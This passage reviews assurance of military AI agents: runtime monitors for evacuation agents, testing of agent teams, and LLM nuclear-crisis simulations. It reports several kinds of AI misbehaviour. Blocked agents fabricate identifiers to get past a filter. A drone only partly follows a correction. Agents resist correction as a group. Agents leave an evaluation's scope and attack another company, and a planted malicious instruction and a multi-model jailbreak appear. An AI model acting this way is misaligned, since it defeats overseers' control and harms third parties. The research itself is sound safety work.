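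Each monitor gives one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. "Presumably" means the verdict is based on a guess, such as a keyword match. The combined verdict is the worst of the three monitors' verdicts. Under the default policy, the system refuses definite violations and refers presumed ones to a human operator. Under the precautionary policy, it refuses both.

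| Spatial | Temporal | Textual | Combined verdict | Default policy | Precautionary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Presumably satisfied | Presumably satisfied | Allow | Allow |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Presumably violated | Presumably violated | Ask the operator | Refuse |
| Satisfied | Violated | Presumably satisfied | Violated | Refuse | Refuse |

The monitors have to judge what a call would bring about, not only the situation before it. Suppose a casualty's record is on a military computer, and the agent asks to open a channel from there to a contractor. No record has moved yet, but the new channel would make the contractor's computer reachable. The system therefore tries out every call:

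1. It applies the call's effects to a copy of the world model, which lists aircraft, routes, records, channels and permissions.
2. The three monitors check the copy.
3. If the policy allows the result, the system carries out the real call.
4. If not, it discards the effects and tells the agent which part of the rule caused the refusal, so that the agent can change its plan.

If the world model shows the contractor's computer in the wrong group, the trial will approve a channel that the rule forbids.

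All the rules concern the present or the past, so the monitors can decide each one immediately. The system cannot express the liveness property that every casualty eventually reaches a surgeon.

### Ammunition on a medical aircraft

Some violations consist of several calls that are each acceptable on their own. In an example from Kekatos and colleagues, the agent makes four:

| Call | Effect | Relevant monitor |
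|---|---|---|
| 1. Request the protective marking | The aircraft flies as a medical aircraft | Temporal: records when the marking began |
| 2. Plan a route across the front line | None yet, and a protected flight may cross | Spatial: finds the route lawful |
| 3. Amend the manifest | The notes now mention ammunition, while the cargo field still reads "cargo" | Textual: finds the word in the notes |
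| 4. Cross the front line | A marked aircraft carries ammunition beyond the line | All three together |

A medical aircraft that carries ammunition loses its legal protection, and displaying the medical emblem is then improper use. The system runs the fourth call on the copy, finds that it would put a marked aircraft beyond the line with ammunition on board, and blocks the crossing. Deliberately deceiving the enemy would be a more serious offence, but the system does not check for this because a monitor cannot establish intent.

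The system uses the spatial monitor's result to decide whether the rule applies. If the aircraft is beyond the line, the system checks its marking and cargo. Otherwise it ignores the rule. Treating the crossing itself as a violation would stop every lawful medical flight. Limiting the rule to aircraft beyond the line may allow more flights, but it never blocks one that the rule would otherwise have allowed.

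But the condition also changes the rule. The standing order forbids marked aircraft from carrying anything outside their medical function and does not mention the front line. A marked aircraft that moved ammunition between two bases behind the line would break the order but not the rule in the monitor. The difference may be deliberate, but a lawyer would have to approve it.

The check also covers only what someone has written down. If soldiers load ammunition without amending the manifest, the textual monitor cannot detect it.

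### How many violations the monitors caught

The researchers wrote nine violating and nine lawful sequences of calls for medical evacuation, and nine of each for military supply. The results were the same in both domains:

| Monitors in use | Violations that succeeded, out of nine |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Any one monitor | 7 |
| Spatial and temporal | 5 |
| Temporal and textual | 4 |
| Spatial and textual | 3 |
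| All three, default policy | 1 |
| All three, precautionary policy | 0 |

Monitors working alone missed 78 per cent of the violations, partly because the spatial and temporal monitors rely on the textual one to identify medical records. When the researchers supplied that information separately, those two monitors together still missed three violations. The one violation that succeeded under the default policy involved a record identified only by keywords, and the system referred it to an operator instead of refusing it.

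None of these combinations blocked a lawful sequence. A simpler program that checked each call without remembering earlier ones missed six of the nine violations and blocked three of the nine lawful sequences.

The monitors missed none of the nine violations, but with so few cases the 95 per cent interval for the miss rate runs from 0 to 29.9 per cent. The researchers therefore generated 400 further cases per domain by varying distances, times, texts and the order of calls. The full set of monitors missed no violations (interval 0 to 1.8 per cent) and blocked no lawful cases (0 to 2.0 per cent). Single monitors missed between 71.4 and 85.4 per cent of violations, and the best pair missed 27.7 per cent.

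The generated cases also exposed a fault that the handwritten ones could not. One part of the program looked up permissions by the partner's name, and another by the group the partner's computer belonged to. As a result, the program refused all 33 lawful requests to open a certain kind of channel until the researchers corrected the fault.

These results are good evidence that the three parts of a clause need checking together, but much weaker evidence about violations that nobody anticipated. Kekatos and colleagues designed the violations to break their own rules, and they warn that this makes the system look better than it otherwise would. All the generated cases were variations on seven types. The supply cases copied the structure of the medical ones, so the matching results show that the method transfers to another domain but do not independently confirm the rates.

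The textual monitor is the weakest part. A manifest that lists "5.56 mm, six boxes" would pass if the keyword list contained "ammunition" but not the calibre. The researchers acknowledge that anyone can defeat the monitor by rewording the text, and suggest replacing it with a trained classifier with a measured error rate.

The temporal rules have better support because an established program, MonPoly, checked them separately on the 18 medical sequences and found violations at the same six moments as the agent's monitors. The spatial and textual monitors had no comparable outside check. The monitors took about five microseconds per call on average, not counting the language model's time, so their speed is not an obstacle.

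### The price of refusal

To measure the effect on missions, the researchers ran 400 simulated episodes with a simple scripted planner in place of the language model. The planner tried to deliver an urgent casualty's record to the fastest facility and did not know the rules for sharing it. The table gives 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| | Without monitors | With monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% (72.6 to 80.9) | 0.0% (0.0 to 1.0) |
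| Episodes with a delivery | 100% | 85.0% (81.2 to 88.2) |

The system refused at least one call in 308 episodes. In 248 of these, the planner used the reason for the refusal to find a lawful solution, typically with two extra calls. For example, it chose another facility or requested the missing authority. In the other 60 episodes, it gave up because it could not reach any permitted facility.

Kekatos and colleagues regard those 60 failures as a trade-off for the guarantee. The monitors did enforce the specification, but a commander might well prefer to break a data-sharing rule if an urgent casualty's treatment depended on it. Such cases would have to quickly reach someone with the authority to make exceptions. If the exceptions were always the same, the rule itself would need changing.

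A smaller experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, and ran 12 episodes per condition. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in its input, the model committed a violation in six episodes without monitors (interval 25.4 to 74.6 per cent) and in none with them (0 to 24.2 per cent). Without the malicious instruction, it committed one violation when unmonitored and none when monitored.

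This shows that the monitors can handle calls from a real language model, but 12 episodes are too few to estimate a failure rate, and current models are far larger. The system refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode when there was no malicious instruction and 2.4 when there was one, so much of the disruption was to ordinary work. Whatever the model, monitors can prevent an effect only if every way the agent could cause it passes through them.

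### When several agents break a rule together

Kekatos and colleagues studied a single agent and left swarms to a companion paper. Suppose two drones are each ordered to destroy a different bridge, under a rule that at least one road to a hospital must stay open. Each drone tries its attack on a copy of the world model in which both bridges are standing. In each trial the other bridge keeps the hospital reachable, so both monitors approve, but once both bridges are destroyed, ambulances cannot get through.

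The spatial monitor could recognise this violation, because it already searches for paths. But the drones would need a shared world model, and the system would have to consider their requests one at a time. After approving the first attack, it would mark that bridge as destroyed before testing the second, even if the first missile was still in the air. That test would then show the hospital cut off.

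This is difficult when the drones lose contact. Each would have to assume that the other might already have attacked, so neither could proceed. The commander could avoid the problem by authorising an attack on only one bridge before take-off. The monitors would also need to distinguish an object that does not exist from one that has not reported its position. The evacuation system treats any spatial condition about an object without a location as false. This is sensible for a record that nobody has created yet, but dangerous if a jammed drone is close to a protected zone.

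Other rules limit a total. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes scoring every action by how hard it is to undo, and making an agent ask for human permission once its scores add up to a set budget. In the paper's worked example, eight surveillance drones have individual budgets of 5 and a shared budget of 25. If each drone uses 4, none exceeds its own budget, but together they use 32, so a monitor has to add up all eight totals to detect the breach.

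A refusal may also reach the wrong agent. If one agent adds ammunition to the manifest and another flies the aircraft, the system stops the pilot at the front line, although the pilot's own plan was lawful. The system would have to send the reason for the refusal to the agent that can remove the ammunition and to the person responsible for both agents.

### An average that hides a misread order

Rules like these help only if the agent has understood its orders. Sahoo proposes testing this before deployment. Officers write typical orders and record exactly what they mean, and a red team adds misleading information such as false sensor data. Evaluators compare the agent's interpretation of each order with the intended meaning and rate the difference from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different). The interpretive alignment score is 1 minus the average difference.

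Suppose an agent receives five orders and its errors are 0, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.9:

score = 1 − (0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.9)/5 = 0.8

Sahoo's alert triggers only when this score falls below 0.7, so a score of 0.8 raises no alert, even though the agent almost completely misread one order, which could be the order to abort. If the agent had 50 orders and understood the other 49 perfectly, the same mistake would leave a score of 0.98.

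The errors are also hard to measure. An agent that reads "stop the attack" as "stop after this attack" has changed only a few words, but the difference could kill people. Sahoo lists designing a measure for such errors as an open problem. The paper illustrates its framework with an invented mission instead of an experiment.

The averaging is easier to fix. Sahoo's overall control score already takes the lowest of six measures, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part. Doing the same for the five orders would give a score of 0.1.

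## Teams of language-model agents in command and control

Armed forces also want language-model agents for command and control, the work of setting military aims, allocating forces and adjusting their tasks as events unfold. These agents usually work in teams, in which an orchestrator divides a task among subagents and then combines their answers. A monitor like the one on the evacuation agent can block a forbidden action by such a team, but it does not show that the combined plan makes sense.

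### Thunderforge and Agent Network

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced a prototype contract for a planning system called Thunderforge. Scale AI leads the work, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Defense One (2025) reported that the system would help the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe develop campaigns, allocate resources and make strategic assessments. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several agents that criticise a war plan from the perspective of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners have overlooked. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise that June, while the project was still at an early stage.

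Agent Network, launched in June 2026, is closer to the fighting. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Agent Network builds on work by Palantir, whose technology underpins the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a Maven user can select a target that AI has detected, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike, all in one interface.

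The Department of War promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout the development and fielding of Agent Network, but named no tests or pass marks. It also said that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That assurance covers the decision to strike, but the agents still influence what the commander knows when making it.

Suppose an agent proposes a building as a target for the ten drones without checking the database that lists it as a school. An officer authorises the attack based on the information he has. The drones have a valid authorisation and follow every rule in their software, where the building is recorded as a military target, but the attack breaks the civilian-objects constraint. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses its own sources in effect makes part of the decision.

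### Eight assumptions behind a test

To find out how much confidence current methods can support, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then asked what each practice assumes about the system under test. This gave eight assumptions in four clusters:

| Cluster | What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
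|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | Agents compose new sequences of actions, and similar-looking actions can have very different effects |
| Specifiability | They know what kinds of input the system will receive | Agents choose which sources to query while they run |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and systems stays fixed | Agents can gain tools and subagents after certification |
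| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Parts behave in the assembly much as they did alone | Agents send one another text that no tester has seen |
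| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Delegation speeds up the work and hides the steps |

An example from Richard and colleagues shows how sorting behaviour into classes can fail. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit to another support area and moving the unit that protects the main attacking force away from its post an hour before the attack. A tester who classes both moves as "unit transfers" might examine only the harmless maintenance move.

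Repeated trials are less informative because an agent's work is a chain of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes 20 steps without error only 82 per cent of the time. Even that figure assumes errors are independent, but an early mistake can make later ones more likely.

Memory causes a different problem, because it can change an agent after testing. Suppose an agent tracks ships through several watches and, during one of them, infers that an unknown vessel is a trawler. An officer on a later watch may read "trawler" without learning that this was a guess. Nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a new test. Clearing the memory would restore the agent that the testers examined but remove the continuity between watches that the navy wanted.

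An unstable objective can be hard to detect from outside because the same behavior can have different causes. An agent that moves drones from the north to the south may have received new intelligence or misunderstood the commander's intent.

Richard and colleagues inferred most of these weaknesses from the properties of agents and from descriptions of the testing methods. They did not test a military system, and classified programmes may use better methods than the public documents describe. The evidence is strongest for composability, where several experiments show teams behaving differently from their members.

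### Three valid plans that cannot work together

Ordinary components exchange data in a fixed format. If a fuel gauge sends a whole number from 0 to 100, a tester can feed all 101 values to the program that receives them. A language-model agent might instead send "fuel should be adequate for the northern brigade if the bridge holds". The receiving agent may keep the condition about the bridge or drop it, and the sending agent may write a different sentence on another run. A tester cannot list all such messages, so testing the receiving agent on its own covers only a few of them.

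Even correct work by every agent can produce a bad plan. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, an orchestrator gives supply, strike and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions and timetables. Suppose, for example, that a brigade has to cross a river from west to east:

| Subagent | Plan | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainment | Deliver fuel to the east bank on Tuesday | The brigade crosses on Monday |
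| Strike | Destroy the enemy's guns on Wednesday with the brigade's rockets, fired from the west bank | The brigade stays on the west bank until Wednesday |
| Collection | Send drones on Thursday to locate the guns | The strike takes place on Friday |

The fuel arrives on the wrong bank, and the strike happens before the drones have found the guns. Testing each of the three subagents' plans separately would reveal no errors. Richard and colleagues point out that officers used to catch such conflicts when they discussed their plans, and that the orchestrator has replaced those discussions.

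A simple program could compare the dates and positions if every subagent had to state them as data. It would need to check all the plans together, because plans that are compatible in pairs can still conflict as a group. If three plans each need 40 trucks and the brigade has 100, there are enough trucks for any two plans, but all three need 120. The program would still miss any assumption that a subagent left out.

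Errors can spread through a team as well. For example, a collection agent might report "possibly two launchers", the next agent might shorten this to "two launchers", and the orchestrator might then tell the commander that the team has identified two launchers. The claim sounds more certain each time an agent repeats it, although no agent has made a new observation.

### How much of a team's success is noise

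Testing the whole team avoids some of these problems, but only if the effect testers are looking for is larger than the chance variation between runs. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured this variation by accident while comparing ways to warn an agent about earlier failed attempts. They tested a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 simulated retail customer-service tasks. On the first attempt at each task there were no failures to share, so two of their set-ups were equivalent and any difference between them was noise.

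In the first round, one of these set-ups succeeded where the other failed on 21 tasks, and the reverse happened on 11, a difference of 10 percentage points between two systems that were supposed to be the same. When the researchers repeated the experiment, each set-up succeeded on 13 tasks that the other failed, so the difference disappeared. A third set-up led one of these two by 18 points in the first round, a statistically significant difference on a standard test, but trailed it by 3 points in the second.

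Richard and colleagues cite Kaliyev and Maryanskyy for the finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent coordination designs are smaller than run-to-run noise, but the original evidence is weaker than that. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy measured the noise in their own shop tasks and compared it with results that other researchers had obtained with different models, tasks and measures. On 30 airline tasks, the noise in their system was about zero. The ten results come from eight papers, and two of them concern Reflexion, a method for a single agent. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the comparison "illustrative rather than systematic", so it does not show that the seven designs fail to help.

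Their experiment does show that a buyer should run the same system twice before crediting an improvement to teamwork. It also gives an idea of how many tasks a fair comparison needs. If two versions of a team each attempt n different tasks and succeed about half the time, the difference between their success rates varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(0.5/n). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ with the usual 5 per cent significance test, Δ must be about 2.8 times that standard deviation. Solving for n gives:

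n ≈ 4/Δ²

Detecting an improvement of 20 percentage points therefore takes about 100 tasks for each version. Detecting an improvement of 5 points takes about 1,600, or about 1,000 if both versions are given the same tasks. Real exercises cannot supply that many tasks. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* describes plans to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, which Indo-Pacific Command holds once a year. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from simulated tasks, and testers would need to show that these tasks resemble real planning.

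### Four claims about a team

Richard and colleagues set out four claims that an assurance case for an agent team would need to support. Some methods exist for each, but all have important limits:

| Claim | A leading method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Composition: testers can measure and explain how the team differs from its parts | Run the same scenarios with different models, structures and coordination rules | There are too many combinations to test them all |
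| Interfaces: testers can observe and describe the messages between agents | Alter the messages and measure what changes | The results cover only the alterations that testers tried |
| Attribution and propagation: testers can trace a failure to its origin and predict how errors spread | Plant known faults and follow them through the team | Unknown kinds of fault may spread differently |
| Emergence: testers can detect new abilities or goals that appear in the group | Monitor the team's behaviour before and after fielding | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

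Richard and colleagues cite two 2026 studies which found that the choice of framework, the software that connects the agents, affects performance about as much as the choice of model. Testers therefore need to vary both. A pairwise plan like the one for swarm trials would reduce the number of tests, but nobody has shown that most faults in agent teams depend on only a few choices.

Security tests also have to cover the whole team. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), described by Richard and colleagues, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone. An attacker can split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. The result shows that testing each model alone can miss a serious weakness. The attacker chose this combination deliberately, however, so the 43 per cent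 figure does not estimate how often an attack on a headquarters system would succeed.

Reid and colleagues (2025) conclude from this kind of result that adding or replacing an agent should reopen the assurance case for the whole team. They also warn against building every agent on the same model. Suppose three agents check a plan and each misses one error in 20. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same error one time in 8,000. If they share a model and miss the same errors, the three together still miss one in 20.

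Testers can check interfaces by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many slightly faulty inputs. In an agent team, they would change a date, remove a condition or insert a false instruction, then see which agents pass the fault on. A stricter message format, with fields for who assigned the task and what authority came with it, would also help. But a correctly formatted message can still be wrong. For example, an order for 40,000 litres of fuel passes a format check even if the depot holds only 4,000.

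Testers need a list of faults to plant when they test attribution and propagation. Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted failures of agent teams into 14 types in three groups: poor specifications, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of results. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy report that Cemri and colleagues attributed about 37 per cent of failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs to breakdowns between agents. Those runs did not come from military headquarters, where enemy deception may cause other types of failure.

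Claims about emergent behaviour are the hardest to support because testers do not know what to look for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had left the authorised scope of a security evaluation and attacked another company, Hugging Face. A monitor can track signs of change, such as how consistently agents respond, which tools they use and how they coordinate. However, an alarm that compares each week only with the one before can miss gradual change. If it triggers at 5 per cent, behaviour that shifts by 2 per cent a week will change by almost half in 20 weeks without setting it off. Also comparing the team with a fixed reference would catch this.

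### Why proofs become harder

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, explains how proof, an alternative to testing, becomes harder as agents are added. For a single agent with a finite model, a common form of model checking takes time that grows as a fixed power of the model's size. For several agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the combined size of their separate models. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it. The problem becomes harder because the agents' possible states multiply, as they did to give ten drones 10²⁷ combinations.

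Questions about strategy can be harder still. A commander might ask whether the strike and collection agents could together cause an unauthorised attack, whatever the other agents did. If each agent sees only part of the situation and remembers everything it has seen, no general procedure can answer such questions. Dantas and colleagues consider hidden information the realistic case, because language-model agents can't observe one another's reasoning. As with neural networks, the limited memory of real agents makes the question answerable in principle, though perhaps not in practice.

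The two studies of multi-agent verification in the review avoided these difficulties by modelling the whole system as a single machine. One treats the language model as a component that may give any answer. A proof based on that assumption can show that no order leaves the system without an officer's signature, if ordinary software enforces that rule, but it cannot show that the order is sensible.

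### Claims with an expiry date

Richard and colleagues do not conclude that armed forces can never justify using agent teams. They think that good evidence could support narrow claims, each with an expiry date and a person responsible for it. A claim for the river-crossing team might read:

*When planning fuel for one brigade, with this model, these three subagents and these databases, the team assigns more fuel than the depots hold on fewer than one run in 100. The claim lapses after 30 days, or as soon as anyone changes the model, the agents or the databases.*

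About 300 suitable runs without this error would support the claim, by the 3/N bound from the swarm trials. The claim is much more useful to a commander than a general statement that the team is reliable, because the commander can tell when it doesn't apply. It does not cover ammunition, two brigades or an enemy who has altered the depot records.

The expiry date is partly a guess, so testers also need a way to notice changes in behaviour before then. They can keep a frozen copy of the certified team and give it a sample of the real inputs. If the fielded team's answers differ from the copy's by more than the normal variation between runs, its memory has probably changed its behaviour. Testers can then alter individual memories to find the cause. This is easier if the system records where each memory came from, but few do.

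Some claims concern how the team reached its answer, since a team can produce a good plan after taking an improper step, such as reading a forbidden file. Testers can have another language model judge each step. But Richard and colleagues report that changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions can raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They recommend using such judges to find runs that need closer review, not for certification.

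Software can block forbidden actions, so claims about them look easier to support, but a blocked agent still has to find a lawful alternative. The scripted evacuation planner usually found one, while other agents have done much worse. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a filter blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often made up account numbers or other identifiers to get round the filter. The study used two fairly small models, so larger ones may do better, and nobody has replicated its figures.

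The rules can also be wrong. On one benchmark in the same review, language models translated planning problems into a formal language. About 96 per cent of the translations had valid grammar, but only 25 to 34 per cent had the right meaning. A headquarters that used a model to turn its orders into rules would need people to check what each rule meant, because a program that checked only the grammar would accept most of the wrong ones.

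Narrow claims therefore seem the right approach, but few are ready for use. They are easiest to support when they concern things software can check, such as fuel or permissions, and much harder to support when they concern the quality of a campaign plan. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that many of the methods have appeared only in preprints and that nobody has validated them in command and control. They also don't specify how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new test.

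### The officer who approves the plan

Most official assurances about these systems depend on a human who can catch the remaining errors. Richard and colleagues note this assumption but do not test it, because that would require experiments with people and a measured baseline for the agents' behaviour. This is a reasonable limit for one paper, but the Department of War's promise to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision depends on the assumption that the paper leaves untested.

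The pace of targeting is already high. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets within weeks during Operation Epic Fury. Even over ten weeks, that would be about 186 targets a day. Judging the officers' supervision would require knowing how many of them shared the work and how long they spent on each target, which the figure does not show.

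Approval rates are a poor measure of whether officers are checking plans. If one plan in 100 is faulty, an officer who catches every fault approves 99, and one who approves everything without reading it approves 100. Richard and colleagues suggest recording rejections and the reasons for them. A stronger test would be to add faulty plans to an officer's ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop anyone carrying them out, and count how many the officer rejects.

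Better agents may make this supervision worse. Research that Richard and colleagues cite found that more automation improves routine performance but leaves operators less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation fails. Explanations help in some tasks, but they can make a wrong answer seem plausible and so lead people to rely on a system too much.

An officer who notices an error still has to correct it. Sahoo proposes measuring whether agents respond by dividing the actual change in behaviour by the change that the officer intended:

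correction impact = actual change / intended change

In an invented scenario, a commander tells surveillance drones to ignore a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere, so its correction impact is 0.4. A commander who saw only the acknowledgement would think the drone had obeyed. To find such problems early, Sahoo recommends sending small, harmless corrections during a mission. Agents cannot distinguish these corrections from routine commands.

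In a team, this measurement has to cover all the agents together. If an officer tells the strike agent to abandon a target and the orchestrator then gives the same target to another subagent, the strike agent has obeyed but the team's plan has not changed. Sahoo also describes how operators could lose control of a whole group. One agent behaves oddly, the others become defensive and resist correction, and each then looks suspicious to the rest. This hypothesis has no experimental support, but testers could look for the effect by planting one faulty agent in a team.

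A narrow claim could cover the officer if it included the number of plans he reviews an hour, the time he has for each and the share of planted faults he catches. This part of the claim would need an expiry date too, because people's attention tends to fall as a system becomes more reliable.

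## Simulated crises between rival language-model agents

A headquarters can test all of its own agents together, but nobody can test them with an opponent's agents, because each side keeps its software secret. A stochastic game can represent two opponents only if the analyst knows what each side's agents can do. Researchers have instead simulated crises in which language models play the leaders of rival states, and recorded how far the conflicts escalate.

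### Eight simulated nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations, all run by the same language model. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Nations could also send one another messages. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

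They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of 2ˣ − 4:

| Level | Kind of action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | De-escalation | −2 |
| 2 | Status quo | 0 |
| 3 | Posturing | 4 |
| 4 | Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| 5 | Violent escalation | 28 |
| 6 | Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A nation's score for the day is the sum over its actions. These are the averages for the neutral scenario:

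| Model | Daily score per nation | Violent non-nuclear actions per run | Nuclear actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues do not consider it representative of the models that people use, but its behavior suggests how much that training matters.

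The score can be misleading. GPT-4 never used violence in this scenario, but its score is more than twice that of Llama-2-Chat, which used nuclear weapons. Most of GPT-4's score came from posturing, and fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. The last column is more useful to a buyer who wants to avoid nuclear war.

GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 over the 14 days. The average also rose in every other combination of model and scenario, but most of these increases were not statistically significant. Rivera and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, and developers have long since replaced the models.

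### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested three newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

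In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced what they intended to do. They then chose an action without seeing the opponent's choice, and this action could differ from the one they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could last up to 40.

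In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. The table shows how often each model reached the highest levels in its 14 games:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

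No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their starting positions.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at the highest levels 60 per cent of its actions were more severe than it had announced. Bluffing is a normal part of strategy, but a tester who had seen either model only in calm conditions would have expected far more restraint than it showed under pressure.

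### How the rules shape the results

Some of the escalation comes from the game itself. Each turn, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead wins. Civilian deaths are not part of the victory conditions. Under these rules a concession usually brings a player closer to defeat, which helps explain the absence of concessions that Payne finds "somewhat alarming".

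The scenarios also encourage the players to use nuclear weapons. One tells both leaders that success "requires decisive nuclear action" before the opponent strikes. That scenario also has a deadline, so the deadline's effect is hard to separate from the story's. Payne acknowledges this problem but thinks the deadline is the likelier cause, because the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios.

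Payne also answers the criticism that the Cold War setting led the models to behave as they did. Each model played both countries, and the three behaved very differently under the same rules. This is good reason to believe that the choice of model matters, but because all three played by the same rules, it does not show that the rate of nuclear use would stay high under different ones.

Payne's method of counting nuclear use may also inflate the rate. His ladder of options places a threat to destroy cities above a strike on a military target, so a game with such a threat but no strike would still count as tactical use.

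The simulation also includes accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with a more severe one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, objects that there were 46 such accidents and that Payne's totals include them without qualification. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began with such an accident. Payne says so in his text, but a reader who saw only the table would think GPT-5.2 was the model most willing to start an all-out war, although Gemini made the only deliberate choice to do so.

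One such choice in 21 games is little evidence of how often it would happen. Even if the games were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1 to 24 per cent.

### Wording, repetition and human players

A model's choice can depend on how someone asks the question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests the effect of language by giving a model the same nine rounds of a crisis in different languages and asking it to choose the tenth move from a scale of 11 actions. The model cannot influence the earlier rounds, so any systematic difference must come from the language. The researchers also report that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A test that asked only the direct question could therefore make a model look safer than it would be when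 advising from a list of options.

Rivera and colleagues tried seven changes to their instructions, such as removing the nations' goals or their history. None significantly changed any model's average score, although GPT-3.5 took fewer violent actions when it had no goals. In the only test that changed the list of actions, they removed messages, so the effect of offering different military options remains unknown.

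The same instructions can also lead to different outcomes on different runs. In some of Rivera and colleagues' simulations, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day, and they could not find a pattern that predicted these jumps. They recommend pausing a simulation just before a severe action and rerunning it from that point many times, which would show whether the model escalates there nearly always or only occasionally. Payne's pairs of models were usually matched only once in each scenario, so his results cannot separate a model's consistent tendencies from chance.

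A different game can produce a much calmer result. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which the AI players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson had expected more escalation from the earlier studies, so they tried raising the stakes. They argue that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from.

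A game that makes everyone escalate shows little about AI, and Payne had no human players for comparison. He reports that a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This supports his concern, but the study used a different game and older models. Payne also points out that no leader has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but unlike those leaders, his models were playing for a score with no real lives at stake.

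It is also unclear whether the models treated the crisis as real. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences. Telling them instead that it was purely a simulation did not significantly change the average scores. Payne's models led countries called Alpha and Beta and received a running territory score, so they had many clues that they were in a game. A model that recognises a game may play to win but be more careful in a real crisis, or it may behave the same way in both. This cannot be settled with simulations, because the evidence would have to come from a real crisis.

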